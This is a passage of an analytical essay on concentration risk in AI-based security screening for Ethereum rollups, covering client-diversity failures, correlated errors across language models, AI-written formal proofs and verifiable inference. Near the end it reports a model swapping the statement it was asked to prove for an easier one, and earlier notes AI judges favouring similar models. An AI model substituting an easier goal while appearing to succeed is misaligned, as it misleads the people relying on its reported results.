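The same failure would have been much worse in Lighthouse, the most popular client. Voting would have dropped to about 41% and finality would have stopped. Prysm's developers cite an estimate from 12 December 2025 that Lighthouse might run on more than 56% of the network, and they list that figure among the consequences of their error. The operators who left Prysm sensibly moved to a program that had just proved reliable, but this weakened the client diversity that had protected them.

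Client diversity had also protected Ethereum less well in an earlier failure. In May 2023 the network lost finality twice in two days, for four rounds of voting and then for nine (a round takes 6.4 minutes). Prysm had about 33% of the network at the time, yet voting participation fell as low as 30.7%, so Prysm can't have been the only client affected. According to Prysm's post-mortem, Teku was affected too. Both clients were processing large numbers of old votes, much like those that overloaded Prysm again in 2025. Lighthouse dropped the old votes and kept running.

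Prysm's developers conceded that Lighthouse's approach was better that day, but said it would have been the wrong one if the network had really split, because a node would have needed those votes to work out which branch to follow. This is a good argument for having clients that differ in design as well as in who wrote them, since two teams that make the same reasonable choice can fail at the same time.

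### Three teams, one wrong address

On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on the test network Holesky. To process new validators' deposits, each execution client needed the address of the program that receives them, which differs by network. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five client teams hadn't set the right address for Holesky. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some of the software used a blank address and some used the one for Ethereum itself.

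When an invalid block arrived, Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted it, and Erigon and Reth rejected it. Most validators ran one of the first three clients, and they built a longer chain on top of the invalid block.

Developers found the cause within an hour, according to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, but the network didn't finalise again until 10 March, two weeks later. Consensus clients struggled to find the correct chain because so many nodes were following the wrong one, and validators who had voted for the bad chain risked a penalty if they switched. Geth's developers told the Ethereum Foundation that some other clients had crashed Geth nodes by forcing them to go back further than they could. The fault had a simpler cause than Prysm's, but recovery took about 75 times as long.

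The Holesky failure is evidence that separate teams aren't enough to prevent shared mistakes. The three teams wrote their programs independently and still left out the same setting, probably because it was easy to forget. No real money was at risk, since Holesky was a test network meant for finding mistakes and its ether was worthless. A missing test-network address also couldn't have caused the same failure on Ethereum.

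### What AI security products lack

Ethereum's clients can back one another up partly because they share a specification. If two clients disagree about a block, at least one has a bug, and the specification usually shows which. But if one AI screener gives a transaction a risk score of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, both may be working as designed. No specification defines the correct score, so comparing the products can reveal a disagreement but not whether either is faulty. Aave's voters had the same problem with a far simpler system when they couldn't tell whether an odd interest rate was an error or a deliberate choice.

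A standard for AI screeners could still specify the format of requests and replies, so that a rollup could replace one product with another in an afternoon. It could also include a public collection of past attacks that every product must catch. The collection would be useful, though it wouldn't show much about whether a product can catch an attack nobody has tried yet.

Independent teams are easier to find among security vendors, since they compete. But Ethereum's client teams publish their code, and grants from the Ethereum Foundation and others have helped keep the less popular clients in development. A commercial screener with 3% of the market would more likely close or sell to a larger rival.

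Anyone can estimate the clients' market shares by studying the network's traffic, and the estimates have changed people's behaviour. At the start of 2024, by most counts, Geth ran on well over two thirds of the network. After a public campaign about that figure, the exchange Coinbase, one of the largest validators, moved part of its stake to Nethermind. The estimates are rough, and the one for Lighthouse shows that publishing a client's share doesn't always keep that share low. There are usually no such estimates for AI security products, because vendors seldom disclose which model they use. Rollups could partly fix this themselves by announcing which screener they run and what it is built on.

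The penalties are the most unusual part of the arrangement. When the protocol punishes validators for contradictory votes, part of the fine depends on how many others committed the same offence within about 36 days:

extra penalty = stake × 3 × share of all stake punished in that period, up to the whole stake

A slashed validator with 32 ETH loses about 1 ETH if 1% of all stake is slashed around the same time, and everything if a third is. Being offline costs much less, but if finality stops for more than a few rounds, the protocol fines absent validators increasing amounts until those still voting hold two thirds of the stake again. The network can therefore eventually recover without intervention. Both rules make it riskier for a validator to use the same software as everyone else.

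The incentive is weak in practice. The fines in May 2023 came to an estimated 28 ETH across the whole network, and in December 2025 there were none of this kind because finality held. An operator choosing a client probably thinks more about reliability and convenience than about a disaster that has never happened on Ethereum itself. But AI security products don't have even a weak incentive of this kind. Vendors can limit their liability by contract, as CrowdStrike says it did with Delta, and a customer that picks the most popular vendor pays no more for adding to the concentration. If anything, the popular choice is safer for the person who makes it, who is unlikely to be blamed for an outage that hit the whole industry. Insurers could change this by charging more to cover companies that depend on the most common models, if they could find out which models those were.

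Ethereum also combines its clients' results. Every node repeats every calculation, and the majority outvotes any minority that gets it wrong. Rollups don't get this protection by using different vendors, because each rollup still relies on one vendor's answer. To copy Ethereum's design, a rollup would have to send each transaction to, say, three screeners and block it only if at least two flagged it. The screeners could work at the same time, so the delay would be small, but the rollup would have to pay all three. It would gain little if they tended to be wrong about the same transactions.

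## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A rollup that sends every transaction to three screeners from three vendors can keep working if one screener crashes, unless the vendors share a supplier that fails, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Cloudflare. How much the extra screeners reduce theft depends on how often they miss the same attacks. Nobody seems to have published that figure for transaction screeners, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on exam questions, code and other tasks. The overlap is well above chance, and it tends to be larger among better models.

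### Two checkers and the attacks they both miss

Suppose two screeners each miss a share p of attacks, and the rollup blocks a transaction if either one objects. A theft succeeds only if both miss it:

share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The correlation between two screeners' misses, r, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the screeners miss exactly the same attacks. If each screener misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% (1% + 0.5 × 9%) when r is 0.5.

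If thieves attempt to steal $20 million a year in attacks of similar size, one screener lets through $2 million. Adding a second cuts this to $200,000 if the two screeners' misses are independent, but only to $1.1 million if the misses are correlated with r = 0.5. In the correlated case, the second screener still saves $900,000 a year, but a buyer who assumed independence would expect it to save $1.8 million.

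Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version of the formula that works for checkers with different error rates. They also point out that two checkers can't share more errors than the better one makes. A single screener that missed 5% of attacks would do better than the pair in the example, which together miss 5.5%.

The rollup could instead block a transaction only when both screeners flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets through more attacks. The table assumes that each screener also flags 2% of legitimate transactions, and that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

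| Rule | Attacks missed, r = 0 | Attacks missed, r = 0.5 | False alarms, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Block if either objects | 1% | 5.5% | 4% | 3% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 14.5% | 0.04% | 1% |

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

The worry about shared mistakes is older than language models. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked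 from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

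Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who have never met get them wrong in the same way.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of voting objected, and the two researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misstated what the experiment did.

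Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on models from several developers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more of them failed the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

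Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed. This two-thirds reduction is large, but if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Changing the programming language or the instructions mattered much less than changing the model. A vendor that runs one model five times with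 different prompts is therefore probably selling less protection than five independent checks would give.

Varying the language can still help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes models that translate a task into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, those figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

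### A better model that leaves everyone worse off

A shared model can also do harm when it works normally and is more accurate than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple hiring market. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which is somewhat more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

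If two firms hiring from the same candidates both use the same algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same errors, and the firm that picks second has to settle for the second name. If they use their own evaluators instead, the second firm's independent ranking often has a different first choice, who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use whatever the other does, even though both firms would be better off if they both relied on their own evaluators.

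The proof assumes that the evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, and that everyone who uses the algorithm gets an identical ranking. It also needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each is better on average than the second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

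Several standard models of ranking errors meet these conditions, but others don't, and in one of those, sharing the algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain by sharing it. The losses can also be small, as in one example with three candidates where the firms did about 4% worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there.

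The theorem applies only partly to protocols, because it depends on rivals competing for the same scarce thing. Two rollups that block the same thief take nothing from each other, so ordinarily both are better off with the more accurate screener. The incentive for every operator to pick the same product still applies. The harm would come if a thief found an attack that the shared screener missed and used it on every chain, a risk closer to the one described in the 2003 warning about Windows.

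### How similar are language models?

Companies that buy from several AI developers hope the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so, using three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

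On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

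The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as r in the formula, because r depends on how often both are wrong at once. A screener that can only allow or block a transaction has one possible wrong answer, so two screeners that are both wrong always agree.

The same study simulated hiring by firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Part of the difference is reasonable, since any competent evaluator would reject applicants who fit the job badly. But the result suggests that a legitimate user whose transaction one rollup blocks by mistake might have trouble on others too, even if they use different models.

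Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that comes closer to r. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the score removes the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. For yes-or-no checkers with equal error rates, the score equals r. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

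Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this pattern. The result is a correlation across multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show why the models' mistakes are becoming more alike or whether the trend will continue.

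Researchers also found that AI models favour similar models when judging answers. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. When the same questions were multiple-choice and marked against known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. A protocol that used one AI model to evaluate another vendor's screener could therefore get too favourable a report if the two were similar.

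### Results from 2026

The models in those two studies are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller pool of 15, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same one.

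All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Some of these failures may be grading errors, because a program did the grading and would have marked a correct answer wrong if it didn't recognise the form. The format of the questions mattered a lot. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same ten.

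Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39 on the main set. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

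With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched the whole panel on this set and beat it on two others. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

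Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 freely downloadable models whether statements were true, and read the models' judgements from both their answers and their internal activity. Under one method of reading internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second method, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy affected the share about as much as correlation did, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A buyer would learn far more by testing two particular products together than by checking that they come from different companies.

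The table shows what the measured correlations would mean for two screeners that each miss 10% of attacks, if the same correlations held for attacks.

| Study | Task | Correlation | Attacks both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging statements, from the models' answers | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| Kohli | Judging sentences and short stories | 0.33 to 0.39 | 4.0 to 4.5% |
| Chen | Exam questions | 0.38 to 0.46 | 4.4 to 5.2% |

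A fourth study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found a much higher figure. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That figure reflects the size and direction of errors in a probability, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Forecasters of any kind also tend to err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, which raises the correlation.

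### Why three are harder to predict than two

With three or more screeners, even accurate correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict how often all of them will miss the same attack. Suppose three screeners each miss 10% of attacks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Any two of them both miss 5.5% of attacks, but all three could miss as few as 1% or as many as 5.5%, depending on how much the pairs' shared misses overlap.

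The miss rate of a two-of-three vote is just as uncertain. If the shared misses all fall on the same attacks, the vote misses 5.5% of attacks. If they are spread across as many attacks as possible, it misses 14.5%, more than a single screener would. Chen proves the general point and found that it matters in practice. On the mathematics problems, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2% of problems, but Chen observed more than twice that share.

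Voting can also reduce accuracy when the models differ in quality. Chen tested every trio from the 15 models. On average, the majority was 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the mixed tests and 10 points less accurate on the harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen used models of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the harder test.

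### Tests on security tasks

Few published studies have tested several models together on security work, and their results conflict. Most involve finding flaws in ordinary source code. None seems to have measured how often leading commercial models miss the same malicious blockchain transactions.

The most encouraging study is *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which reports that models often missed vulnerable code that others caught. A group of models could therefore find more flaws than any one of them, provided the group can raise an alarm without a majority.

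*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested a group of models that reported a flaw only if 60% of them agreed. Most individual models were better than the group at finding vulnerabilities, because the rule discarded correct warnings from a minority. The group did reduce false alarms when checking whether a patch had worked.

Results for repairing flaws are less promising. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 models tried to fix 56 flaws, and only two of the flaws were fixed by exactly one model. Adding more models to the group would therefore have gained little. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4 and the small Mistral 7B, are now far behind current ones.

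Letting any one checker raise an alarm can produce many false alarms. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a group of AI agents with different jobs, such as looking for security flaws or for incorrect results. When a warning from any agent was enough, the group caught 82.7% of vulnerable code but also flagged 85.0% of harmless code, so a warning was almost no help in distinguishing the two. A weighted vote reduced the false alarms to 35.3% but caught only 37.7% of vulnerable code. The agents had different roles but did not necessarily use different models, so this is better evidence about voting rules than about buying from several vendors.

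These tests also use flaws collected in advance. A thief can keep looking for an attack that gets past every screener, so a correlation measured on a fixed set of flaws probably understates the danger.

### The price of a second opinion

False alarms are the drawback of using several screeners that users would notice first. On a chain that handles a million transactions a day, one screener with Forta's claimed error rate would wrongly block about ten. Three such screeners could wrongly block up to 30 if any one of them could refuse a transaction. A two-of-three vote would wrongly block at most 15, and far fewer if the screeners rarely made the same mistake, but it would also let through attacks that only one of them had caught.

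Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that producing N independent versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as producing one, and that language models have made this much cheaper. But a rollup that buys finished products still pays each vendor's price. It could save money by sending only large withdrawals to the second and third screeners, though thieves might then split their thefts into smaller withdrawals.

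The slowest screener can also hold up a transaction. If each of the three answers within the time limit 99% of the time, and their delays are unrelated, all three answer in time for only about 97% of transactions. When any screener can refuse a transaction, the rollup has to decide whether to let the other 3% through or block them. A two-of-three vote is quicker because it can finish as soon as two screeners agree.

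Before paying for a second screener, a rollup could test it and its current one on the same past attacks. If each missed 20 of 200 attacks, including 11 that both missed, the correlation between their misses would be 0.5. With so few cases, the true share of attacks that both miss could plausibly be from 3 to 10%. Both vendors may also have trained on those attacks, so the test should include some that are too recent for either to have seen. If the two products mostly miss the same attacks, the rollup might do better to buy a single, more accurate screener and keep a cheaper one ready to take over during an outage.

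## Proofs that anyone can check

A rollup that adds a second screener gets another opinion but still has to trust the screener's supplier. For some security work, an AI model can instead write a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If enough security work could take this form, it would matter less that only a few companies can build the best models, because nobody would have to trust those companies to get the results right.

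The technique, formal verification, is decades old, but it was too laborious for most software until language models learned to write the proofs. It has four parts:

- The specification is an exact statement of what a program should do.
- The program is the code itself.
- The proof is a chain of logical steps from the code to the specification.
- The proof checker is a small program that tests every step.

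### A transfer that never creates tokens

Suppose a token program keeps a list of balances and moves x tokens like this:

1. Read the sender's balance, a, and the recipient's balance, b.
2. Stop if a is less than x.
3. Set the sender's balance to a − x.
4. Set the recipient's balance to b + x.

The specification is that a transfer never changes the total supply, which is the sum of all balances. The proof looks easy, because nobody else's balance changes and

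(a − x) + (b + x) = a + b

If Alice has 70 tokens and sends 20 to Bob, who has 30, they end up with 50 each and the total is still 100. A thousand tests with different pairs of people would pass too.

A proof checker would still reject this proof, because it assumes that the sender and the recipient are different. If Alice sends 20 tokens to herself, step 1 reads her balance of 70 twice. Step 3 sets it to 50 and step 4 sets it to 90, creating 20 tokens from nothing. Reading the recipient's balance after step 3 fixes this. Alice's balance then goes from 70 to 50 and back to 70, and the proof works whether or not the sender and recipient are the same. The proof must also rule out a balance too big for the computer to store. Since b + x can't exceed the total supply, it's enough that the supply fits. If transfers are the only way to change balances, a proof for one transfer covers any number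 of them.

The checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense here without doing harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

But the specification doesn't cover who may spend the tokens. If the program let a thief send Alice's 70 tokens to himself, the total would still be 100 and the proof would still be valid.

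### Buterin's case for trusting code

In January, Vitalik Buterin complained about protocols that only "high priests" understand. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026), published on 18 May, discusses formal verification in response to the fear that AI will find bugs faster than defenders can fix them. Some people had concluded that defenders must outspend attackers on AI, or that developers should stop publishing their code. Buterin thinks that security would depend on economies of scale if building a secure system were no easier than breaking into one. He argues that people need to be able to trust code, even when attackers have powerful AI, so that they don't have to trust a few powerful organisations. With a complete proof, a user doesn't have to read the whole program, only the statements proved about it.

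He thinks this works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. One example is the software for STARKs, which are compact cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. The software is very complicated, but its main security property can be stated in one sentence: if the software accepts a proof that program P turns input x into output y, then either the claim is true or somebody has broken the underlying hash function, a standard cryptographic tool.

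Proofs could also spare programmers from choosing between code that runs fast and code that people can read. An AI could write a fast version of a program in low-level machine instructions, then prove that it behaves the same as a slow, readable version. The evm-asm project is trying this for the part of Ethereum that runs programs.

Buterin imagines verifying only a small "secure core" of software, which would manage money and permissions. The programs around it would be less reliable and have only the permissions they need. Ethereum would be one such core, and the central part of an operating system would be another.

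Much of the essay is about how verified software has failed. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), produced faulty code because its model of the chip left out a limit on the size of a number. A cryptographic library from the company Cryspen gave wrong results on some chips because its developers hadn't finished the proofs for the code those chips used. Proofs about code also don't cover attacks that measure a device's power use, which can sometimes reveal a secret key. Buterin concedes that ten versions of Ethereum's program-running software could all be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw, though he thinks this is less likely than a fatal flaw in one of today's versions.

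In his view, the most basic limit is that nobody can write down everything people want from a program, so no proof can show that the program does it. He therefore treats proofs, tests and other automatic checks as ways to state the same intention several times and check whether the statements agree. That position is easy to defend, but his prediction that bugs in the secure core will stop being inevitable is harder to accept, because his own examples of failure come from compilers and cryptography, which any secure core would rely on.

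### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported a much larger trial. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are reusable pieces of code. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took experts 20 person-years.

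The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on widely used software. A fuzz test feeds a program many strange inputs and watches for crashes, but it covers only the inputs it tries. Claude turned such tests into theorems about every possible input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing their own internal checks. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Claude had to patch some libraries before it could prove this, because they contained bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years.

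The theorems are about the compiled code, the instructions a chip runs. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this means nobody has to trust the compiler, and that one model of the machine works for libraries written in many languages. But users have to trust that the models of the chip and of Linux are accurate, and Keles thinks both need more checking. Most servers also use kinds of chip that these proofs don't cover, so a company that wanted the same guarantee for its own machines would need new proofs.

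People still had to decide what to prove. To avoid writing a separate specification for each library, they reused existing tests and checked only whether each library could crash. This made the project possible at such a scale, but it kept the guarantee narrow. A decompression library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it. The faulty price update at Aave would have passed too, since nothing crashed. Ruling out memory errors is still a substantial benefit, because attackers often use them to take over machines.

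*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the result in its title, though Keles puts it at a billion lines. People don't need to read that much, and couldn't, because the checker verifies the proofs for them.

### Bugs outside the proof

The best test of such proofs comes from lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. It was then heavily tested with Claude's help. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results, which show no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs depend on to run.

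This is good evidence that proofs work where developers apply them, but the runtime bug also points to a risk of concentration. If hundreds of protocols verified their software with Lean and ran it on Lean's runtime, a flaw in the runtime could affect all of them at once, however different their programs were. A flaw in the checker would be worse, because a model could exploit it to get a false proof accepted. Checkers are small, though, so writing a second one independently is far cheaper than building a second frontier model.

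Some gaps come from what developers assume without proof. SP1, made by the company Succinct, produces cryptographic proofs that other programs ran correctly. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that SP1 itself was formally verified. The claim relied on some standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's checker, and on some that were not standard. The developers had assumed that the statements they proved about separate parts of the system fitted together, that its memory behaved consistently, and that certain lookup tables were right. They published these assumptions, and an outsider could check them against the code. LlamaRisk could never do this with Chaos Labs' engine.

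A program can also come to differ from the model that its developers verified. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from the Monad blockchain's rules for reserve balances. Verification caught errors in the design, but it could miss errors in code that differed from the verified design.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* separates mistakes in implementing a specification from mistakes in the specification. A proof would catch the bug that let Alice create tokens by paying herself, because the program broke its specification. It wouldn't catch a flaw that let a thief spend her tokens, because the specification didn't require that only Alice could spend them.

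Good specifications therefore matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but others have also found it to be the hard part. Succinct used Claude to verify 30 pages of its own mathematics, which exposed a real error. But its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that writing the "trusted base", the definitions that people must check for themselves, was harder than writing the proofs.

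Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". A protocol's voters could reasonably insist on this before paying for a proof, for example by asking for a one-page list of what the developers proved, assumed and left out.

### Who can write the proofs

If the best models are the only practical way to write large proofs, protocols will still depend on the companies that own those models. This dependence is milder than relying on a live screener, which a shutdown like the one in June would stop. A finished proof would stay valid, and anyone could still check it.

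An update to the code usually needs an updated proof, and no volunteer team could maintain millions of lines of proof by hand. If the team lost access to its AI model just before an urgent repair, it would have to either publish the repair without a proof or delay it.

Other models can write some of the proofs. Buterin found that both Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek 4 Pro could do so. He also tried Leanstral, a smaller model with published weights that he could run on his laptop, and thought it slightly less effective than DeepSeek but still very effective. It produced about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 1.3 million a day. If a line of proof takes ten tokens, that laptop would need nearly four years to write 180 million lines, even if every line were right the first time. Leanstral would be more practical for a proof of a few thousand lines about a crypto token program,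 and most protocols need something closer to that.

Leanstral once replaced the statement Buterin had asked it to prove with an easier one. A checker would accept the proof, because it is a valid proof of the easier statement. Somebody therefore has to read the final statement and confirm that it is the right one. Buterin admits that one of his own examples, about a type of digital signature, is barely readable. The "high priests" he complained about would remain, but they would explain a page rather than a whole program, and more people could check their explanation.

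### Proving which model answered

Another kind of proof concerns inference, the running of a trained model. Verifiable inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. Customers have reason to want this because a vendor could charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. Allen and colleagues, researchers mostly from the IC3 blockchain research initiative, note that organisations often claim to run one program while people suspect them of running another.

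Their survey describes two main ways to produce the evidence. Trusted hardware of the kind BuilderNet uses can run the model and issue a certificate for the result, but users must trust the chip's maker, and the hardware may be open to physical attacks. Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems, and checking one typically takes much less computation than rerunning the model. In principle, they could also let a vendor such as Forta keep its model secret while proving to every customer that it ran the same model.

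Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, free software that lets a client verify which model answered a prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only part of their network for each piece of text.) Constantin (2026) repeats the description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, and this seems fair.

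Suppose a rollup pays $1,000 a day to screen a million transactions, and proving an answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as producing it. Proving every answer would cost $70,000 to $95,000 a day, while proving a random 1% would cost $700 to $950. If the vendor secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in a hundred, the sample would include about 100 of the day's 10,000 substitutions. Spot checks could therefore be affordable now, provided the vendor can't tell in advance which answers the rollup will check. However, these checks would usually reveal a substitution only after the transaction had gone through.

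The survey suggests that tools like these, already common in crypto, could make AI systems harder to tamper with. It also argues that guardrails inside a model won't be enough once AI agents can act on real infrastructure. But it calls for more rigorous comparisons of the costs of decentralised AI and ordinary centralised services. A protocol that used either kind of evidence today would be an early adopter.

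Even a perfect certificate shows only which model answered, not whether the answer was right. If a screener approves a theft, the certificate proves only that the advertised screener approved it. Similarly, a trusted computer can prove that it fetched one of the model's inputs, such as a price, from a particular website, but not that the price was right.

Verifiable computation would still have helped in Aave's dispute over interest rates. Evidence of which program ran, and on what inputs, could have shown in minutes whether the change came from the formula or the firm.

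### Decisions without a specification

Some of the most valuable security work has no exact specification. In an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The payment instruction may have looked like a genuine one. It was fraudulent because the customer hadn't wanted to send the money, and no program can determine that from the instruction.

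A bank could specify a rough substitute, such as "hold any payment over $1 million to a new recipient", and prove that its software always applies this rule. But the rule would also hold a legitimate deposit on a new office, and it would miss a theft of $900,000. Banks use trained models because the signs of fraud are too varied to write down exactly.

When screening transactions, a rollup can specify some attacks precisely, such as any transaction that creates tokens without permission, and block them with ordinary verified code. Whether other transactions are attacks depends on context. For example, a large withdrawal could be a theft, or an owner moving savings to a safer place. In these cases, the rollup still has to rely on a model's judgement and on whoever supplies the model.

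### Which layers proofs can free

The benefits differ across the five layers of the stack.

| Layer | What proofs can do | What the protocol still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Show where the data came from | The accuracy of the source, and whoever owns the records of past attacks |
| Model | Show which model ran, and make it safe to use proofs from a model nobody trusts | The model's judgement in live decisions, and access to a capable model when code changes |
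| Vendor's product | Show that its code has stated properties | The parts and properties that nobody verified |
| Operator | Show that it ran the agreed program | Its willingness to keep the service running |
| Permission to act | Show that the code limits what the screener can do | Whoever sets the limits or can change the code |

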